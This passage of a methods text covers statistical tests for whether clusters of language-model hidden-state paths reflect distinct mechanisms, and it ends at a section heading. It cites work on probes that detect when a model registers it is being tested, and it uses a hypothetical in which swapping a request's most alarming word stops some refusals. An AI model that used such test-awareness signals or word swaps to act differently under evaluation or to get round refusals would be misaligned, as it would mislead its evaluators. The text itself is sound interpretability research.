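$$D = \min_{G}\,\max_x\, |F_n(x)-G(x)|,$$

where $G$ ranges over all distributions with one peak. A large dip rejects a single peak without assuming a bell curve. It can miss real groups, since two equally common bell curves with the same spread have two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

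To apply the dip test to paths, we have to project them onto a line. If the paths have more dimensions than there are paths, we can almost always find a line that puts any chosen half of them at $+1$ and the rest at $-1$, so two peaks along a line chosen from the same data are not evidence of two groups. Sample splitting does work here, because we choose the line using half the paths, project the other half onto it, and test the projected values without assigning them to groups.

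In *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, Helgeson and Bair (2016) avoid choosing a line by comparing $W_k$ with its value in simulated data that have one peak but need not be Gaussian.

### One Gaussian with the same covariance

*SigClust* is a test built around a single Gaussian distribution. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) describes the procedure:

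1. Split the real data with 2-means and compute the cluster index $W_2/W_1$, the share of variance left within groups.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the data, and simulate hundreds or thousands of data sets from it.
3. Split each simulated set with 2-means and compute its index.
4. Report how often a simulated index is as low as the real one.

When the data come from a single bell curve, the real and simulated indices are both about 0.36, so the test correctly gives no evidence of more than one group. The 2014 paper extends the procedure to the branches of a hierarchical tree, so it is suitable for testing dendrograms built from path distances.

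SigClust tests whether the paths come from a single Gaussian, so it may also reject a single group that is skewed or curved. The covariance is hard to estimate from few paths in many dimensions. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) addresses this by adjusting the estimated variances before the simulation.

SigClust may also miss a rare route. Suppose 3% of paths lie 4 standard deviations from the rest. Separating them removes about 0.47 units of variance, while splitting the rest in half along another direction removes about 0.6, so 2-means makes the second split. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes a case where the standard test could not confirm a small group of outliers.

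### BIC and held-out likelihood

For mixture models, the usual way to choose the number of components $K$ is the *Bayesian information criterion*:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + m\log N,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $m$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of paths. The lowest value wins, and comparing $K=1$ with $K=2$ gives evidence for or against a second component.

In high dimensions, the result depends heavily on which covariances the components are allowed to have. With 40 numbers per path, a second Gaussian with its own covariance adds 861 parameters. For 400 paths, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 6.4 per path to offset the BIC penalty for them. Two equally common routes 10 standard deviations apart in one direction would raise it by only about 2 per path, roughly half of that from overfitting. If both components share a covariance matrix, the second adds only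 41 parameters, and a rise of 0.3 per path is enough.

BIC can also favour too many components. With plenty of data, the model with the best BIC may use several Gaussians to fit one skewed bundle. Carson and Reisizadeh chose their four regimes partly by BIC, and showed that a single Gaussian fitted the sizes of the prediction errors badly. That poor fit could come from four groups or from one group with a non-Gaussian shape. Their BIC calculation also treated steps from the same answer as independent evidence.

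*Held-out likelihood* replaces the penalty with a direct check. We fit each model to part of the data and compare the average $\log p(\text{path})$ on the rest, keeping all samples from one prompt on the same side of the split. Two components without correlations may still beat one such component just by imitating a single tilted bundle, so the one-component model should have a full covariance matrix. The choice of noise model had a similar effect when Quemy compared two ways of predicting the next layer. The nearest-neighbour method beat a linear map at all 12 transitions when both used the same kind of noise model, but the linear map won at eight of them when only it could model correlated noise.

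### Agreement between halves and resamples

Another approach is to cluster two halves of the data separately and see whether the groups agree. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes how to do this with k-means. Researchers also assign each path to the nearest centre from the other half, so every path has two labels to compare. They can also cluster many overlapping subsamples and compare how the shared paths are grouped.

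The *adjusted Rand index* measures agreement over pairs of paths. Let $R$ be the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, either together or apart, and $E$ the share expected from random groupings with the same sizes. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R-E}{1-E},$$

which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Normalised mutual information* measures how much one label tells us about the other:

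$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)},$$

where $I$ is the information shared by groupings $U$ and $V$, and $H$ is the entropy of each. NMI has no correction for chance, so random groupings with many small groups can score well above 0.

High agreement is possible even when there is only one group. If we draw two sets of 200 paths from one bell curve and run k-means with $k=2$, it cuts both near the middle. The two cuts put about 95% of paths on the same side, for an ARI of about 0.8. Von Luxburg explains that, with enough data, k-means is stable for any $k$ if it always finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Whether it is unique depends mostly on symmetry, not on the true number of groups. Stability is therefore weaker evidence that $k$ is right than instability is that $k$ is too large. In high dimensions, k-means may also cut both halves of the data along the same dominant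 direction, such as the subject of the prompt.

Stability scores also need a null model, because they can indicate several groups when there is only one. John and colleagues applied a popular resampling method to simulated data with one group, and its stability score was best for ten groups, the largest number they tried. Their own method compares the score for the real data with scores for data simulated from a single Gaussian with the same correlations. They used it to reanalyse a lupus data set and a breast cancer data set, in each of which earlier studies had reported seven subtypes. No number of groups was significant in either, and the lowest p-values were 0.15 for lupus and 0.27 for breast cancer.

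### Null models that keep paths smooth

A common way to make data without groups is to shuffle each variable separately. For layer paths, this means shuffling the states at each layer among the paths. This preserves the distribution at each layer but joins the start of one path to the middle of another.

Suppose all the paths belong to one bundle and each keeps the same offset from the mean through 30 layers, with offsets drawn from a bell curve. Cutting the bundle in half explains 64% of the variance, as before. After the shuffle, the offsets at different layers are unrelated, and in a large sample the best cut explains only about 2%. Comparing 64% with 2% would seem to give overwhelming evidence for groups in a single bundle, but the difference arises because paths are smooth, which we already knew.

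Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of many neurons over time. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points preserves the correlations between neurons but destroys smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the reverse. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* instead applies a method by Elsayed and Cunningham that generates artificial data with the same means and covariances across time, neurons and conditions, but as little other structure as possible.

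For hidden states, layers take the place of time, components the place of neurons, and paths the place of conditions. We should not match the covariances between paths, because they reflect which paths resemble each other, so matching them would build any groups into the null model. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses versions of the method that match only some of the covariances. With 30 layers and 40 components, matching only the layer and component covariances takes 1,285 numbers, compared with 720,600 for the full covariance of the path.

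An alternative is to simulate the paths layer by layer. Sarfati and colleagues closely reproduced the spread of real paths over a few layers of GPT-2 with one linear rule plus random noise. Over a whole network, however, adding fresh noise at each layer makes the simulated paths spread too little, as in Quemy's simulations. His remedy is to reuse errors from real paths, which could reintroduce the separate routes. Drawing the errors from one Gaussian with the right covariances between layers should let them persist across layers without creating groups.

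Whichever null we use, we have to put every simulated set through the same scaling, dimensionality reduction, distance measure and clustering as the real data. If $b$ of $B$ simulated sets score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

### Smooth curves from random walks

Smoothness can also mislead in plots. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied what principal component analysis does to a path whose every step is random. For a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, they showed that component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

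$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

In a principal component analysis of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. Along component $k$, the position at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting the second component against the first therefore gives an arch, and other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

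A token path that traces an arch may seem to have a beginning, a turning point and an end even when its steps have no preferred direction. Variance concentrated in a few components is equally weak evidence. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that reasoning paths collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces, but a random walk does too when measured by variance explained.

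The proof covers a single walk. Pooling many independent walks weakens the effect because it spreads the variance over more components. Averaging the walks does not weaken it, because the average of several random walks is itself a random walk. Plots of each cluster's mean path are therefore especially likely to show regular curves, and it is useful to compare them with the same plots for simulated walks.

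### Calibration on cases with known answers

We can also test a clustering method on networks whose internal states we already know. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues did this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state. They trained the networks on 59 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. For example, recognising strings with an even number of a's takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

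The researchers ran the same strings through each network and its machine, so every hidden state had a true label. They then clustered the hidden states without the labels and measured how mixed each cluster was. If a share $p_q$ of cluster $c$ belongs to true state $q$, its ambiguity is

$$\text{amb}(c) = -\sum_q p_q \log_{n} p_q,$$

where $n$ is the number of true states. It is 0 for a pure cluster and 1 for an even mixture of all the states.

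Across 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy, k-means gave perfectly pure clusters for 58% of the networks when allowed $8n$ clusters. The mean ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. A linear classifier trained with the true labels separated the states perfectly for 91% of the networks. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction in many of the networks where k-means failed to recover it.

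A network may represent one true state in several separate regions, so counting clusters could overcount routes. Eight clusters could all be parts of one route. High purity is also trivial to achieve when clusters are tiny. The mean shift method reached almost perfect purity but sometimes found 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 hidden states.

Muškardin and colleagues preferred ambiguity to NMI because NMI can penalise harmless splitting more than real mistakes. For example, if there are four equally common true states, splitting each into four pure clusters gives an NMI of 0.67, while four clusters with 10% of the hidden states in the wrong one give 0.69.

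This study tested clusters of single states in small recurrent networks, so its success rate may not carry over to whole paths in language models. A closer test would build two known routes into a small transformer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two suitable mechanisms, both of which keep track of a sequence of rearrangements. Models using one of them compute whether the rearrangement so far is odd or even at about layer 2, before they have the exact answer.

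We could build both mechanisms into one model as separate branches, with a switch that depends on some property of the input, such as its first rearrangement. Every run would then reach the correct answer by a known route. We would cluster the paths without using the route labels, compute the ARI between the clusters and the labels, and disable each branch in turn to confirm that only its own runs fail. The control would be a twin model with the same switch but two identical branches. If the method reports two routes there too, it is detecting the switch rather than a difference in mechanism. We could also make one route rarer, or the branches more alike, to see how rare a route or how small a difference the method can detect. Planted routes are probably more distinct than natural ones, so good results would set an upper limit on what to expect with natural routes.

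### Several groups, or these groups

A test can correctly reject a single group even when the algorithm has returned the wrong groups. Suppose four routes form the corners of a square. Any good test will reject a single group, but k-means with $k=2$ will merge the routes in pairs, sometimes into left and right and sometimes into top and bottom, and both groupings are wrong because there are four routes.

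In lung cancer data, John and colleagues found that two groups fitted best, with a p-value of 0.0018, but the four groups in the original study were also significant, with a p-value of 0.0032. Both p-values come from comparing a grouping with a single Gaussian, so they don't show that two groups are better than four.

To support particular groups, we need evidence about which paths belong together. The same paths should stay together across split halves, scalings and clustering methods more often than they do in the smooth null model. The groups should also predict something we did not use to form them. Groups that reflect two prompt templates could pass all of these tests, so passing them does not show that the groups are different routes.

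## Ruling out prompt format, length and position

A prompt template changes the hidden states of every run that uses it in much the same way, so groups that reflect templates can be extremely stable. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how stable such an effect can be. The study wrapped identical tasks in wording that either announces a test of the model or suggests ordinary use. The difference between the average hidden states of the two sets gives a direction, which researchers use to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Six wordings of each kind gave 36 directions for each of ten models, one for each pairing.

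When Noël rebuilt a direction from a different half of the tasks, the two versions had a cosine of 0.9995. When he changed the wording, the cosine fell to 0.37. Every direction would have looked almost perfectly reproducible in a split-half test, even though only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

Groups of hidden-state paths carry the same risk. Refusals may group by prompt template, just as the molecular paths grouped by simulation method. They may also group by language, topic, length or position in the text.

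### Language and topic

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these effects directly. They rewrote each of 30 logical arguments, 8 to 16 steps long, for different topics (20 in all) and in four languages. They fed these texts to several models and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each step to get one path per text. The table shows how similar two paths were in Qwen3 0.6B when their texts shared one property. The first two columns are average cosines and the third is a correlation.

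| Shared property | Hidden states | Change from step to step | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Clustering the hidden states themselves would probably group them by the four languages. Language affects the changes between steps less, because subtracting one state from the next removes anything that stays constant along the path. Differencing is therefore an easy first control, but it also removes any constant offset that distinguishes a route.

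When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps, the curvature similarity for shared logic fell from 0.53 to 0.02, while the hidden-state similarity for shared language stayed at 0.81. The curvature therefore depends on the order of the steps. It may also depend on sentence length, since two versions of one argument probably have their long and short sentences in the same places, and shuffling disrupts that pattern too.

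### Circuits that group by template

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, clustered circuits rather than hidden-state paths. A *circuit* consists of the model components that led to an answer and the signals between them. The researchers traced one for each correct completion of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary".

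Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. Many of these are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For each head, the method finds the contributions from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to the token it attended to. It then repeats this for the earlier heads. The resulting circuit is a set of connections, each labelled with the direction in hidden-state space that it uses. For two circuits $A$ and $B$, the distance is

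$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

and Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by average linkage.

The 3,000 prompts combined two orders of the names with 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, and wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

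A second set had 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. In Gemma they grouped by language only. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also clustered circuits, and each cluster contained a single task and often a single prompt variant.

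All of Franco and colleagues' circuits led to a correct answer. Someone who clustered the mGPT circuits without recording name order or language could have reported up to eight routes to a correct answer.

### Position in the text

Position can create groups even when every prompt has the same template. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each step's label. For each step number, they trained a linear classifier to separate that step's states from all the others. Accuracy for Step 1 was above 0.99 at every layer, and for later steps it rose above 0.90 in deeper layers. Clustering the pooled states might therefore just recover the step numbers.

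Sun and colleagues attribute these regions to progress in the reasoning rather than to formatting. When they applied the classifiers to answers written without a required format, the best accuracies were 0.83 to 0.93, compared with an average of 0.59 for classifiers trained on shuffled step labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that detects how much text has gone before would also transfer, since later steps follow earlier ones in any format. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to position as well as to progress, so the comparison doesn't separate the two. The baseline may also be too low. A typical answer with labelled steps had 4.6 steps and one answer marker, so a classifier that always predicts "not Step 2" would be right about 82% of the time. Comparing different steps at the same token position would be a better test.

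*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did control for position. In the study, gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door, and reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers forced an answer at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning and recorded the model's probabilities for the four directions. They defined *commitment* as the point after which the most probable direction never changed.

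They then averaged the layer 15 hidden states within each sentence, reduced the averages to 100 principal components, and clustered 25,000 sentences. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. For the main analysis they used k-means with 12 clusters, which assigns every sentence. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model committed, but 5.9% of control sentences at matched positions in the same decisions. Ordinary progress through the text is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

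It is less clear that this cluster represents commitment, because it misses 86% of the commitment sentences. It was also 1.64 times as common at changes of preference in general as at randomly placed events in the same decisions. Commitment usually coincides with the last such change, so the two results may well be the same effect. The large unassigned share suggests that k-means divided a continuum, although density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions.

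### Length

Length affects many of the numbers we might use to describe a path. One example is *directness*, the distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the path:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

In a random walk of $T$ equal steps, the distance from the start grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ while the path length grows as $T$, so directness (distance divided by path length) is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. It falls from 0.10 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400, although the process is the same, so clustering by directness would separate short answers from long ones.

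Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how much this matters. They recorded token paths from six models trained to reason and from matched models without that training, on 500 problems in each of three subjects. In competitive programming, the reasoning models' paths were less direct on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But harder problems also led to longer answers. To correct for this, the researchers fitted

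$$D = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log N + \varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, and correlated difficulty with the remainder $\varepsilon$. The median correlation became +0.41, compared with −0.04 for the models without reasoning training. In mathematics, the corrected values were +0.05 and −0.11. In logic puzzles they were +0.26 and +0.24, so there the effect was not specific to reasoning models.

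Results can also depend on the choice of length correction. Using $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $\log N$ gave very similar corrected values (rank correlation 0.96), but comparing answers within length bins gave a rank correlation of −0.62 with the main correction. The gap between reasoning and other models in programming remained under all four corrections that Gjølbye and colleagues tried, though its size varied. A finding about path shape should therefore hold under at least one regression and one form of matching.

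### A crossed design with 100 prompts

We can separate the effects of template and content by writing each piece of content in every template. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, 25 for each combination of two templates (a direct question or a request for a story) and two subjects (poisons or fraud), and clustering the paths gives two groups of 50.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
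| Direct question | 40 | 10 |
| Story | 10 | 40 |
| Poisons | 27 | 23 |
| Fraud | 23 | 27 |

The adjusted Rand index is 0.35 between cluster and template, and about 0 between cluster and subject. If all the direct questions had been about poisons and all the stories about fraud, we could not have separated the effect of template from that of subject.

Next, we replace the most alarming word in each request and run the model again. It now stops refusing in 40 cases.

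| Stopped refusing | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Story | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All prompts | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Within each template, the two clusters behave identically, although the bottom row suggests that cluster 1 is a route triggered by single words. If we shuffled the cluster labels among all 100 prompts, only about 2% of shuffles would produce a difference of 24 points or more in either direction.

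The right test is to shuffle the labels *within templates*:

1. Keep each prompt's template and result, and shuffle the cluster labels only among prompts with the same template.
2. Recompute the difference between the clusters over all prompts.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

Here the shuffled differences average exactly 24 points, so the real difference is unremarkable. The clusters add nothing to what the template already predicts.

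Samples from the same prompt should move together in the shuffle. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) shows the danger of counting tokens as separate evidence. Two of its measures differed significantly between groups in most of 20 runs when the test counted tokens, but in at most one run when it counted prompts.

### Matching, repeated sampling and new templates

We match on length by sorting the runs into bins by number of tokens and drawing equal numbers from each cluster in every bin. If a difference between clusters disappears after matching, length may have caused it. We match on position by comparing each event with a control at a similar point in the same run, as Okcu and colleagues did. Both methods discard data, and neither removes the effect of the template.

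Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrates the last point with a probe for whether a prompt is a test. The training data were 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 ordinary chat requests, matched on length in 30 bins. When a language model rewrote chat requests in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The error fell to 7.2% for a second probe trained on tests and ordinary requests in both formats. But the new test prompts came from the same four data sets as the training prompts, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise the data sets.

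Sampling one prompt many times avoids differences in template, language and topic, but it misses any route that a prompt triggers every time. The answers also differ in length, so we may need to match them on length too.

A stricter test is to cluster the paths from some templates, assign paths from new templates to the nearest cluster, and check whether the clusters still predict something outside the paths, such as the effect of replacing a word. A change of format can matter a lot. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the format it was trained on, but only 0.60 on free-form answers to the same benchmark, where guessing would give 0.50.

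Two templates are too few for such a test. Noël estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the standard score for test awareness ranks models. The reliability would reach only 0.021 with one pair of wordings and unlimited tasks, but 0.541 with unlimited wordings. With 100 prompts, 20 templates with five contents each would probably be more informative than two templates with 50 each.

### When the template changes the mechanism

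Clusters that match the prompt templates may still correspond to different routes, because a template can cause the model to use a different mechanism. In the hypothetical example, replacing a word stopped 60% of the refusals to direct questions but only 20% of the refusals to stories. The model may refuse the two kinds of request in different ways, in which case the clusters reflect that difference imperfectly.

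Franco and colleagues found evidence that name order seems to change how GPT-2 Small finds the correct name. One attention head helps to copy that name to the end of the sentence in both orders, but it receives different signals. When the correct name comes second in the opening clause, the signals mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head lacks that cue and relies on more general cues from the sentence structure. In Pythia, the circuits for two wordings used mostly the same heads in the same way, apart from some extra processing to handle a second "to" in one of the sentences, so they look like small variations on one method. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they use one representative circuit per cluster and language models wrote the descriptions of the signals.

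An instruction can also change how a model represents the rest of its input. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), asking a model to classify its input made malicious inputs easier to detect across data sets, even when the classes had meaningless labels. Treating format as a fixed offset added to otherwise unchanged hidden states would miss this effect.

Subtracting each template's own mean path, instead of a single mean path, can also hide differences between routes. If every direct question takes one route and every story takes another, the subtraction erases the difference between their average paths.

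Subtracting template means can be worse when template and route overlap only partly. Suppose the two routes are at $+1$ and $-1$ in some direction, and 80% of direct questions but only 20% of stories take the first route. The template means are then $+0.6$ for direct questions and $-0.6$ for stories. After subtraction, direct questions on the first route are at $+0.4$, stories on the first route are at $+1.6$, and stories on the second route are at $-0.4$. Direct questions on the first route are now closer to stories on the second route than to stories on the first.

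We can reduce this problem by estimating the template means from requests that the model accepts. If a template shifts the hidden states of accepted and refused requests equally, the shift probably comes from the template itself, and subtracting it should leave the differences specific to refusal. A shift that appears only in refusals is more likely to reflect a distinct route to refusal.

The most informative prompts are those that fall into a cluster made up mostly of another template's prompts. In the example, ten direct questions fell into cluster 2, which consists mostly of stories. They responded to the changed word at a rate of 60%, like the other direct questions, rather than near 20%, like the stories. This suggests that the template predicts the model's behaviour better than the cluster does, although ten prompts are too few to be sure. If every prompt in a template falls into the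 same cluster, this comparison is impossible, and testing whether the clusters reflect different routes or only different templates requires an intervention that disables part of one supposed route.

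## Testing by intervention whether groups use different mechanisms

An intervention changes a hidden state or switches off part of the network during a run. If the outcome then changes, the altered part influenced the outcome. To support a claim about separate routes, the intervention must also affect the groups of paths differently.

### Patching within and across groups

*Patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run at the same layer. Researchers usually patch between runs with different outcomes, such as a correct answer and a hallucinated one. As in the coin-toss example, swapping states between two runs with the same outcome may not change that outcome, so we need runs in which it no longer occurs.

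Suppose we have two groups of refusals. A test at one layer could go as follows:

1. Edit a prompt from group 1 slightly, so that the model now answers it.
2. Run the edited prompt, but replace one hidden state with the state from a different refusal in group 1.
3. Repeat this with a state from a refusal in group 2.
4. Measure how much of the refusal returns in each case:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{edited}}}.$$

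Here $m$ is a score for the outcome, often a *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for one set of next tokens (in this case, those that begin a refusal) minus its score for another set.

If states from group 1 restore 80% of the refusal in group 1's runs and states from group 2 restore 75%, the two groups' states are nearly interchangeable at that layer. If states from group 2 restore only 10%, the groups may use different mechanisms, or they may store the same information at different tokens or in different formats. States from unrelated runs should restore almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this control, along with removing the same states and testing on new families of prompts.

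In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) patched between two kinds of prompt, using 17 simple tasks and 13 models. One kind describes the task ("The capital city of Japan is") and the other gives examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task. For instance, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" for both prompts above. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of these heads.

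Yang and colleagues then averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them into the bare prompt "Japan:". Outputs from either kind raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The effect accounted for 10 to 90% of performance, depending on the task. For some tasks, most of the mechanism therefore lies outside these heads. The paper also cites earlier work in which models used mostly different heads to represent the task for the two kinds of prompt, so prompts can share one part of a mechanism and differ in another.

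This study compared components across prompts that the researchers had already sorted, rather than clustering paths. But its results suggest that two groups of paths might differ only in how strongly the same mechanism is active. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the shared heads more strongly, and amplifying those heads fixed some of the failures.

### Double dissociation

We can also remove components instead of exchanging states. Researchers call this *ablation*. They set a component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. The strongest design for routes uses two sets of components and two groups of runs. The numbers in this hypothetical table are the shares of runs that still reach the outcome:

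| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Remove set A | 20% | 85% |
| Remove set B | 85% | 20% |

This pattern is a *double dissociation*. Either of the last two rows alone would be much weaker evidence. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, and the score is usually about 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2. Removing anything that adds 2 points to the score would then stop the refusals only in group 1, even though both groups use the same mechanism. Set B rules out this explanation because removing it disrupts refusals in group 2, which should have been the more robust group.

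Components can look specific to a group by chance, so we have to choose sets A and B on some of the prompts and test them on others. We should also assign the test prompts to groups before the intervention. Removing random sets of the same size shows how much damage to expect from any removal.

Showing that a cell barely changes takes more data than showing a large drop. With 20 prompts per group, a drop from 90% to 20% is unmistakable, but an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%, so set A might matter to group 2 as well. With 200 prompts, the range narrows to about 79% to 89%.

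Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a double dissociation in Llama-2-7b between *token induction heads*, which copy text one token at a time, and *concept induction heads*, which copy whole words by meaning. With the concept heads removed, the model got worse at translating and producing synonyms but could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads impaired its copying of nonsense but not the other two tasks. Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

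Translation and nonsense copying are different tasks, so these routes lead to different outcomes. Copying lists of English words is closer to our problem, because either set of heads can do it. Removing either set alone left accuracy high. Two routes to one outcome can therefore produce no dissociation if each can replace the other within the same run. In that case we have to remove both sets and check that this does more damage than removing random sets of the same total size.

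The result also depends on how we define the outcome. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7b to copy whole sentences, it paraphrased them instead. A measure of whether the meaning survived would have missed most of this change.

Sometimes the two sets of components overlap too much to separate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal made models answer like people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. Removing the two sets produced different patterns of errors, but across 13 pairs of sets, they had 383 heads in common, compared with 156 expected by chance, excluding heads that tied in both rankings.

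### One-way effects and transfer

If instead removing set A stops the outcome in both groups, while removing set B stops it only in group 2, then group 2's mechanism may contain group 1's and add a further step. Alternatively, set A might do something that every run needs, such as reading the instruction.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides many one-way results. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks by changing, for instance, the number of names in a sentence. For each variant they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the 5% of connections between components that mattered most, and 200 new prompts to test it. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. *Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

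$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

The researchers then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. A transfer counted as failed if the circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, transfer worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

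One task lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, above that variant's own circuit at 0.80. (A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.)

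The first-box and eighth-box circuits are the same size, and their reported overlap implies that they share about 58% of their connections, so neither circuit contains the other. The eighth-box mechanism may still contain the first-box mechanism, but the containment would have to hold for a smaller core of essential connections.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, but these failures are partial. In GPT-2, the circuit for sentences with ordinary names scored 0.56 on sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", while the circuit for those sentences scored 0.83. In the other direction, the "Person X" and "Person Y" circuit scored 0.60 on sentences with ordinary names, while the ordinary-name circuit scored 0.73. One of the other failures exceeded its threshold by less than a percentage point.

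The thresholds are also probably too low. They account for random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of only 0.58. This is close to the median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so much of the difference between circuits may be noise from the search.

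The researchers also grouped prompts without using the variant labels. They scored how much each connection contributed to the answer on each prompt, reduced the scores to 20 principal components, and ran k-means. This method clusters prompts by which connections contribute to the answer, not by hidden-state paths. In all seven two-way failures, the variants mostly fell into separate clusters, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to the number of variants.

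The researchers then found a circuit for each cluster. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, but random groups of prompts also showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method therefore seems to detect only the clearest differences, and some of those may come from the variants' wording.

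A single circuit can work for every run even when the runs take different routes. When the researchers mixed addition problems with the box task, the resulting circuit for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where the addition circuit alone scored −0.17. About 70% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in only one of the two single-task circuits, so it had combined two mechanisms.

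Two circuits with little overlap can each perform the same task, so finding them does not prove that a model has two routes. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences with the correct name, and penalised each new circuit for reusing earlier connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each achieved 100% accuracy on the task when the researchers switched off the rest of the model.

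If two searches on the same prompts can give such different circuits, then different circuits for two clusters may come only from the search, not from a difference between the clusters. It is also unclear whether the intact model uses both circuits, because a circuit that works in isolation does not necessarily work within the rest of the network. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for choosing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained.

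### Where routes merge

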